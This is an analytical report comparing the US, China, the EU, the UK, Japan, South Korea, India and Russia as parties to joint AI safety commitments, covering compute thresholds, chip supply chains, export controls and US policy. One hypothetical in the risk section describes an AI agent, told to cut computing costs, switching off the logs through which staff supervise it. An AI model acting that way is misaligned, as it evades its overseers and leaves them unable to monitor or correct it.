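# Comparing eight AI powers as parties to joint safety commitments: the US, China, the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia

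## What a joint safety commitment asks of a government, and five tests for judging one

A joint safety commitment is a political or legally binding promise that two or more governments make to each other about how companies and state agencies build, test, release or use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Commentators often say a shared set of such promises would need eight governments ("the eight"): the United States, China, the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. They differ considerably in how much of the technology they control and in what they can order companies to do.

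The usual argument for acting jointly is that acting alone does not work, and the textbook chapter *International Governance* gives three reasons. No country has a monopoly on AI development, so strict rules in one country don't bind developers elsewhere. Harm from a large cyberattack, for example, crosses borders. And a government that regulates first may fear falling behind, which lowers standards everywhere. The chapter also describes a partial exception called the "Brussels effect", in which companies that want to sell in Europe sometimes apply EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more. The EU therefore gets some of the benefits of an agreement without negotiating one, but the effect doesn't extend to militaries or to companies that don't want to sell in Europe.

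### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That boundary moves as models improve, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed size. Its definition also includes specialised models and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention).

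Lawmakers want something they can measure before anyone has tested the finished model, and several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times the operations each chip completes per second. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk", and a US executive order, since revoked, required disclosures about models above 10²⁶ (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026, *State of AI Governance, 2025*, the yearly report of the Takshashila Institution in India). South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses 10²⁶ as part of its definition of high-performance AI.

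A threshold of this kind is easy to state, but developers can easily stay below it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, for the full training of its V3 model (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). If we assume, reasonably, that each chip managed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the total is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the Korean one. DeepSeek then showed with its R1 model that further training of an existing model could produce strong reasoning. The EU's Act addresses the problem by including other criteria, such as capability evaluations and the number of users. If two governments agree only on a compute threshold, it may stop covering the models they were worried about.

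The dangers that commitments address fall into three kinds.

- **Misuse** is deliberate harm by a person with access to a model. A criminal group might use one to find weaknesses in a hospital's network and write the code for the attack.
- **Accident or loss of control** needs no malicious user. A company might tell an agent to cut computing costs, and the agent might switch off the logs through which staff supervise it.
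- **Military escalation** arises between states. An AI warning system might classify an exercise as an attack and recommend a response, and the other side might react to that response before any official has established the mistake.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The World Internet Conference judges that misuse has already caused considerable tangible harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control remain poorly understood. It does not cover military uses. The dangers also require action from different parts of a government. Reducing misuse mostly means regulating companies, but to reduce the risk of escalation a government has to restrain its own armed forces, and a company regulator can do little to help with that.

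### Declarations, agreements, treaties and pledges

A political declaration creates no legal duty and does not change domestic law. Governments that sign one risk their reputation if they break it, and a partner that feels let down can complain or retaliate but cannot sue. The best-known example is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 on the risks of frontier AI. Declarations still have some value because they are quick to negotiate and can publicly commit a leader to a position that officials then work from.

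A treaty binds the states that consent to it. For most treaties, a state must ratify as well as sign before it is bound. In the United States, ratification requires the support of two thirds of the senators present. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) bars a party from using its own law to excuse a breach. A treaty does not normally bind companies directly, so the government needs a domestic statute, or existing powers, to make a developer comply.

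In US law, an executive agreement is an international agreement that the president concludes without the two-thirds Senate vote, on the basis of a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. In international law, it can bind the United States as firmly as a treaty does. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea took this form, which suited it because it governed two navies that already took orders from their governments. But if an executive agreement to restrict what private laboratories may train rests on the president's constitutional powers alone, it adds little to the authority over companies that Congress has already granted.

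Company pledges do not bind governments. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the 2024 Seoul summit, developers promised to assess their models, set capability thresholds and mitigate risks. A company can usually rewrite such a pledge. A consumer regulator may be able to act against a firm that misrepresents its conduct, but only for the deception, and other governments have no claim on the firm. When a government offers its companies' pledges as its contribution to a deal, its partners should ask what it would do if a company withdrew.

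### Why the EU is a party

The EU can sign commitments in its own right even though it is not a state, as it did at Bletchley alongside 28 countries. Its founding treaties give it legal personality and the power to conclude international agreements in fields where its member states have transferred authority. If an agreement would affect common EU rules, only the Union can conclude it. The AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU market, so the Union, rather than France or Germany, is the natural counterpart for an agreement on the duties of companies that place general-purpose models on that market.

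The Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, so members control their own armed forces and intelligence services and, in France's case, nuclear weapons. The AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. The EU can therefore promise a good deal about the AI that companies sell in Europe, but very little about what its members' armies do. Member states also share in enforcement, which Prabhakar and colleagues describe as divided between the Commission, its AI Office and national institutions. An agreement that covered both commercial models and military use would probably have to be "mixed", with both the Union and its members joining, and national ratifications can take years.

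### The five tests

Five questions separate a government that could keep a given promise from one that could only make it.

| Test | Question | One kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the government have jurisdiction over the models, chips or data centres that the commitment must cover? | The location and ownership of developers, chip plants and large data centres |
| Willingness | Does the commitment serve the government's stated aims, or at least not defeat them? | National strategies and the budgets behind them |
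| Legal power | Can the government make its developers and its own agencies do what it has promised? | Statutes in force, including their penalties and exemptions |
| Checkability | Could the other parties find out that the government had broken the promise? | Access for outside testers or inspectors |
| Durability | Is the promise likely to survive a change of leader, a crisis or a commercial loss? | What became of the government's earlier promises under such strain |

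Willingness is probably the easiest of these to misjudge, because speeches are easy to make. Budgets and concessions are better evidence. Checkability depends heavily on what the promise covers. *International Governance* distinguishes checks on a single model, on the organisation that builds it and on the jurisdiction's rules as a whole. Foreign officials can read a published law remotely, but they can't find out that way whether a company has trained a model it never announced.

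Adding up a government's scores on the five tests can be misleading. For example, two invented governments could be scored on a commitment to test every frontier model before release and block any that fails. On each of the five tests, a government scores 0 if it fails, 1 if it passes in part and 2 if it passes fully.

| Test | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 2 |
| Willingness | 2 | 1 |
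| Legal power | 0 | 1 |
| Checkability | 2 | 1 |
| Durability | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** |

Government A has the higher total but cannot deliver. It hosts the developers, it wants the agreement, its partners could see whether it complied, and its politics are stable. But no law allows it to order a test or stop a release, so a single company could defeat the commitment by refusing to comply. Government B is lukewarm about the agreement and its law has gaps. It might deliver a limited version, with delays and exceptions, which would be a poor result but better than A's.

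The lowest score on any test that the commitment depends on is a better guide than the total, because a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on another. Enthusiasm, for example, can't make up for a missing statute. By this measure, A gets 0 and B gets 1.

Changing the weights does not fix the total. B scores higher than A only if legal power has more weight than willingness, checkability and durability combined. Another government might score zero on durability instead, and accounting for that would require durability to have more weight than the other three combined, but no single set of weights can meet both conditions.

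The lowest-score rule has its own weaknesses. Someone still has to decide where a 0 ends and a 1 begins. The rule also doesn't measure how hard a failing is to repair. A legislature that wants to can pass a statute in a year, while a reputation for abandoning agreements may take far longer to mend. Each score also applies only to a particular government making a particular commitment. If A promised only to warn partners of a serious AI incident it already knew about, it would need authority only over its own officials and would probably pass.

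### What published rankings measure

Several organisations already compare how governments handle AI. Goswami and colleagues, for example, score the United States, the EU, China and India from 0 to 10 on transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitical considerations, societal wellbeing and state capacity to govern. The scores are their own judgements, which they acknowledge are partly subjective. A larger problem for judging joint commitments is that the geopolitical score measures whether a state can secure the building blocks of AI and deny them to others. A government could score well through the very policies that make its rivals reluctant to sign anything with it. The Goswami report's account of who signed what also needs checking, because its summary lists the EU as declining to sign at the Paris summit of February 2025, while Prabhakar and colleagues name the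 United Kingdom.

Counting words avoids some of that subjectivity but measures only what a text emphasizes. Du (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, coded EU, US and Chinese documents from 2017 to 2024, together with technical standards from the engineering body IEEE, and measured how often each theme came up. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the Chinese mentions of regulatory approaches, and international cooperation mechanisms made up 34.7% of the American mentions of global considerations. The US documents also predate January 2025, when a new administration revoked its predecessor's main executive order on AI, and word counts can't capture that kind of reversal.

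A much wider index, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), scores 135 countries and jurisdictions out of 100 on human-rights-based governance, using evidence on topics from children's rights and labour protection to low-carbon energy. The United Kingdom comes 7th, Japan 24th, the United States 27th, South Korea 37th, China 42nd and India 46th. Latvia is 9th, and the Kyrgyz Republic is 31st, ahead of South Korea and China. These rankings suit the index's own purpose, but they don't show which governments matter most in negotiating limits on frontier training. The index does not assess the conduct of AI companies. Nor does it directly assess whether measures achieve their aims, according to its method paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026). Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active,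 so the existence of a law is weak evidence even for the legal power test.

Averaging makes matters worse by hiding which powers a government has. One component in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) averages such unlike things as the status of a country's AI regulatory body, its AI legislation and its corruption rating. A founding AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) scores 10 and the absence of a general AI law scores 0, for an average of 5. A proposed institute scores 2 and a partially enforced law scores 8, which also average 5. The first government can test models but may be unable to compel anyone, while the second has a law it can partly enforce but no institute yet to test models.

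Prabhakar and colleagues rate national policy from 1 to 5 on detailed sub-criteria and average the results into five categories, each worth a fifth of the total. A gain of three points on innovation would therefore cancel a loss of three points on safety, and they advise readers to start from the category results because a high total can hide a weak category. They also separate legal force from detail, which is useful for the legal power test. On legal force alone, the EU and South Korean AI laws would each score 5, and Singapore's thorough but voluntary framework would score 2. However, they have not yet scored any government's complete set of policies, and their method assesses policy on paper, not its enforcement.

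The World Internet Conference goes further and publishes no country totals or rankings, instead placing 24 countries in tiers on 22 indicators. Its writing group comes from Beijing institutions, which is relevant to any judgement it makes on China. Sixteen of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for setting standards. Only seven have them for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders, and six for reporting incidents, although joint commitments depend most on these activities.

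As catalogues of laws and institutions, these studies provide evidence for the legal power test and some for checkability. They provide little evidence on whether a government controls the relevant models and chips, or would keep its word to a rival. The World Internet Conference, Prabhakar and colleagues, Goswami and colleagues, and Du all leave out Russia.

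## Measuring which governments have frontier AI within their reach

Most published figures that bear on the capability test describe companies or places, and a government may control less than either suggests. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) breaks the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records separately where firms are headquartered and where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded positions, while Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnamese territory accounts for four. A government can usually fine a company headquartered in its country, and it can inspect or close a plant on its soil, but Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection alone establishes control.

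### Leading models

Counting large models by country is the simplest measure. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and assigns each to the country of the main organisation its authors work for. The data come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, chips and data centres. The threshold is only a hundredth of the EU's 10²⁵ and corresponds to training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a country can raise its total with models that no frontier commitment would cover. A British total that includes Google DeepMind's models also overstates what the UK government could order, because DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

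South Korea's position depends heavily on whether models are counted or weighted by training compute. It came in the top five for "notable" models in Stanford University's AI Index 2026, according to Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China*. But the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch's database, according to Poleg's data dashboard as of August 2026. A Korean model can be notable even if it was trained with a tiny fraction of the compute used for the leading American models.

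Most of the other governments have their own AI developers. France has Mistral, the best-known European maker of general-purpose models. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage build large models in South Korea, as do Preferred Networks, NTT and Sakana AI in Japan. Sarvam AI trains models for Indian languages, and in Russia the main developers are Yandex and Sber, a state-controlled bank. Given the training totals above, none of them can be working at the scale of the leading American developers.

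### How far Chinese and open models trail

Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. No government can recall a model once its weights are published. The gap between American and Chinese models therefore lets negotiators roughly estimate how long a limit on closed American models would hold before people could download something comparable.

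Stanford's AI Index measures the gap between US and Chinese models with scores from Arena, a site where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, from the US company Anthropic, led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a second-hand compilation of public data, puts the gap at roughly 2.7%. That percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage even though the votes stayed the same.

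The gap in points is more informative. On this kind of rating scale, a model that leads by *d* points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. For a 39-point lead that is about 56%, so users would prefer the Chinese model's answer in roughly 44 of every 100 direct comparisons.

Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, instead measures the American lead in time and estimates it at around 6.5 months. IFP used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The United States has roughly 16 times as much training compute as China, which on its own would imply a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If IFP is right, the length of the lead depends partly on how well American companies guard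 access to their models.

The gap seems to be wider for cyber tasks. A joint US–UK assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 and soon made open-weight, performed significantly below the newest American models. The gap is probably wider here because a network attack takes a long chain of correct steps, while an Arena user judges single answers that both models may handle well.

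Chinese models, however, are often ahead by volume of use. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In the week to 12 October, DeepSeek accounted for 35.1% of the tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) processed by the top 20 models on OpenRouter, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*. Low prices explain much of this, and American models still take the larger share of spending.

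Given these results, an agreement on cyber misuse could reasonably start with the American models, but an agreement on the release of open models would achieve very little without China.

### Computing power

Analysts usually convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The unit makes totals easy to compare but ignores memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H200's processing performance but 83% of its memory bandwidth, according to *Chip Wars* (2025), a set of charts from the Japanese bank MUFG. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate text, so H100-equivalents understate how useful an H20 is for running models. Epoch AI now publishes a separate index that accounts for memory and the links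 between chips. Its *AI chips* records that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

Epoch AI's newest estimates use customs records to locate AI chips, a method that works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% when measured by number of chips rather than performance, which implies that the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

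An older method counts the large computing clusters that researchers can identify. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of these clusters' combined performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the UK, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal roles. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. It would be safer to treat China's share as a range from around 10% to possibly more than 15%.

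Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the location of chips doesn't show who owns or uses them. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) describes the American 75% as compute that the country "controls", a claim that location data can't support. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but some of it is outside the US. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

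The difference between location and use is large for China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad, mostly in the Malaysian state of Johor. If the 10% above covers only chips inside China, adding the rented ones would raise the figure to about 12.5%, although the two estimates come from different models. Rented chips also tend to be in bigger clusters. They make up about a third of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

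Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total compute. If China promised to declare all large clusters, some companies would therefore have to admit to holding illegally exported chips.

Data on individual sites are more concrete but cover less. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres that Epoch tracks, including those under construction. Those 60 account for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Huawei's large site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site,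 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Some widely shared rankings fail simple arithmetic. A chart on Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, places the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s, but the most powerful chip in MUFG's comparison has less than four times the processing performance of an H200, which is about level with an H100 on this measure. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Epoch counted 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026, less than half the chart's total of 39.6 million for the US alone. The chart may count planned capacity as existing capacity.

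### Spending and talent

Spending figures make the American lead look even larger. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures that Heffernan reports. This comparison leaves out much of the money Chinese governments invest in companies through state-backed funds. The ratio is smaller for capital spending by the largest technology companies. Goldman Sachs projected about $764 billion for five American companies in 2026 and $102 billion for four Chinese ones. That projection may still understate Chinese spending, since OhmyNews reports that ByteDance alone is raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion.

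A dollar also buys different amounts of compute in different places. Epoch estimates that the Horinger site cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Even if chips made up only half of that, Huawei would be paying about $40,000 for the performance of an H200, which MUFG prices at around $30,000.

Talent is the hardest of these measures to connect to a government. Heffernan reports that China leads in AI papers, citations and patents, with about 74% of the AI patents granted, but these counts are weak evidence of who can train a frontier model. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which includes skills in a wider index of AI readiness, places China, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States in its top tier, along with Canada and Singapore. It puts India one tier below, mainly on the strength of its workforce. According to Daily Excelsior's *India ranked an 'AI Rising Contender'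 by BCG*, BCG observes that "compute can be procured in months, but talent cannot". That is a good reason for a country to train engineers, but a skilled workforce gives its government little to offer in a safety agreement, because people can move abroad and governments can rarely stop them.

### Control through the chip supply chain

A government with no frontier developer may still control something every frontier developer needs. Making an AI chip takes several steps, and a few countries dominate each one.

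American companies lead in design. MUFG puts the US share at 66% of the market for design software and reusable circuit designs, and 73% of the design of logic chips, which do the calculations. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that factories need to print the finest circuits. Japanese companies dominate the supply of several materials, including silicon wafers and photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits), and Japan's Tokyo Electron is a major supplier of equipment. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips and packages them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor.

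South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *2–全球AI綜合國力與九大核心資源分佈深度分析報告* (陳, 2026), an article from a Taiwanese news outlet, puts Samsung and SK Hynix's share of the world's HBM at over 90%. That is probably too high, because the American company Micron also makes HBM, but Nvidia could not replace the Korean supply quickly. China also has leverage over raw materials, as the leading processor of gallium, germanium and rare earths.

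Huawei shows how much a shortage of one input, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), can limit a country. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. That is a combined ratio of about 99 to 1, so without foreign memory Huawei's output would fall to around 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply would raise that to only about 11%.

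Countries that train their own models to be independent of the United States still mostly use American chips. *세계 각국 소버린 AI, 엔비디아에 종속"…한국은 예외?* (박, 2026) reports on a study by the research firm Counterpoint of more than 170 models from 55 countries other than the United States and China. Nvidia's chips ran 92.4% of the models, AMD's 4.1% and Cerebras's 1.7%. The article presents South Korea as a partial exception because several of its developers use AMD. But all three companies are American, and their chips together ran 98% of the models.

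Withholding an input is most useful for limiting how much compute a country can build up. It does little to enforce a promise about testing or incident reports. The Dutch government, for example, can refuse an export licence for a new ASML machine, but refusing gives it no information about what a customer trains on chips made with the machines already installed.

### US export controls

The United States has used its position in the supply chain to impose export controls. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they also bind companies in Taiwan and South Korea.

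The policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into tiers for chip exports and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of the H200 to China, with a 25% surcharge payable to the US government. BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the category that covered model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

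The rule that made this change took effect on 19 November 2026 and is mainly meant to restrict rented compute. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies from China, Russia or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If the data centre won't give information about its customers, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

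The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. If each chip managed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster of 760 would need about 17 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Chinese companies that stay under the limit could still run many models, but could not train a frontier model on a cluster this small in a useful time.

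To curb smuggling, the rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In the same rule, BIS made it harder for factories and packaging companies to clear advanced chips for Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung soon paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to press reports that ChinaTalk cites.

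Whether the rule will work is uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of China's rented compute the rule stops would set China's frontier compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The United States would have to stop more than half of the rented compute to gain the six months in the article's title. The rule exempts systems that recommend content, which could be a large gap because ByteDance is probably the biggest customer of the main Johor sites. On ChinaTalk's reading, the rule also doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent from data centres inside the United States. BIS will decide licences case by case and has not stated what it will consider.

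The legal basis may not hold either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and that it supported a bill to extend its powers. A company that loses customers could argue in court that Congress never gave BIS this authority.

Despite these doubts, the controls give Washington influence over foreign data centres that no other government has. Frequent changes to the controls make that influence less valuable as part of a lasting commitment.

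### The eight compared

The table's compute shares for the United States and China are Epoch's estimates of what each has acquired since 2022. MUFG estimated the EU's share, and the Indian news outlet ABP Live estimated India's, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Government | Main developers | Share of AI compute | Other recent evidence | Hold on the chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
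| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 72% | $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 | Chip design and design software |
| China | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | About 10% | $12.4 billion of private AI investment in 2025 | Gallium, germanium, rare earths |
| EU | Mistral | Under 5% | No member state in BCG's top tier | EUV machines |
| UK | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | Part of the 18% outside the US and China | BCG's top tier | Processor designs, which buyers can replace |
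| Japan | Preferred Networks, NTT, Sakana AI | Part of the same 18% | BCG's top tier | Wafers, photoresists, equipment |
| South Korea | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | Part of the same 18% | Top five for notable models | High-bandwidth memory |
| India | Sarvam AI | 1.6% | Nearly 1.8 GW of data centres of all kinds in mid-2026 | None |
| Russia | Yandex, Sber | Part of the same 18% | Under the strictest US chip controls | None |

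The United States and China host frontier developers, with China about half a year behind by IFP's estimate. The UK only partly belongs in this group. It has jurisdiction over Google DeepMind's offices and staff in London, but the parent company could move sensitive work elsewhere if British rules became too strict.

The EU, Japan and South Korea hold inputs that frontier developers need. The Netherlands has most of the EU's power over these inputs, because national authorities issue export licences under common EU rules. Europe's computing capacity is small but growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe, including Norway and the UK, will have about 2 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, if companies and governments build most of what they have announced.

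India and Russia have neither a frontier developer nor a necessary input. India's position could improve because foreign companies are quickly building data centres there, although Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that much of the country's existing compute goes unused at home. Much of the new capacity will belong to American companies, so India will have the land, the power supply and the right to inspect, but less say over what runs there. Russia's position is weaker because US controls cut it off from the best chips and, since November, from large-scale rented compute.

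The list of eight leaves out several places that matter more to the supply of compute than some of its members. Taiwan is the most important, since almost every advanced AI chip passes through it. A commitment to register or limit chips would be much easier to check there than in thousands of data centres. But most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state and China claims it, so the eight would probably have to cover its companies through US export rules or a separate arrangement.

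The Gulf states have money, cheap energy and large building plans. The UAE is developing a 5 GW AI campus with the United States. The campus would have more than twice the AI data-centre capacity expected across Europe at the end of 2026. For now, the UAE's advanced chips are mostly American and need US licences, so Washington can influence what happens there.

Malaysia hosts most of the known overseas compute that Chinese companies rent. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the eight powers agreed to limit large training runs, they would need that information from Malaysia, which would not be a party to the agreement.

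## The United States: most of the frontier, and little federal law

American companies build most frontier models, and most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. But a president who signed a joint safety commitment would need a law to make those companies comply. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, so federal officials rely on voluntary arrangements and powers Congress granted for other purposes. Some states have gone further, against the administration's wishes.

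### What the administration wants

The Trump administration's first aim is to stay ahead of China. The White House's AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Under the plan, the administration also wants to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and promote rules there that favour innovation, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

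Trump was blunter about international rules at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (quoted in The Daily Jagran, 2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", has been the administration's official term for AI since September and does not imply that the technology exceeds human ability. Trump also called SI "almost completely good" but said that it had "bad elements" which the country must manage carefully.

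He didn't say what the bad elements were. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, focuses on cyberattacks and the theft of American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

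"Globalist regulation" is also a vague phrase. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The administration evidently will sign joint declarations that protect American technology. It would probably agree to exchange warnings about cyberattacks but not to limit AI training.

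### What federal agencies can require

Executive Order 14409 is the closest the US has to a federal testing scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

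The scheme is voluntary, and the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), bars officials from using it as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. The 30 days also come just before release, so a company could already have used a model internally for months.

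The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also depends on consent. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST could examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and NIST is only consulted. CAISI can share testing methods with foreign institutes fairly easily, but results from classified NSA tests will be much harder to share.

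On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used a far stronger power. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, in the US or abroad, could use Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials were apparently worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. The licence requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by switching off both models for everyone. The requirement was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

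According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 to general customers, but Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

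Washington can therefore, in practice, take a model off the market within hours. But export law applies to foreigners' access, so it doesn't let Commerce order a safety test, halt a training run or stop a company from serving only Americans. Commerce has since rescinded its general controls on model weights, so doing this again would probably require another order addressed to a named company. The episode may also have discouraged voluntary testing, because a developer that shows officials a weakness could now fear a suspension.

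Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk after it insisted on safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. News Anyway reports that one court refused to suspend the label and another judge later paused it. The administration punished a supplier for seeking limits on military AI, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to negotiate them.

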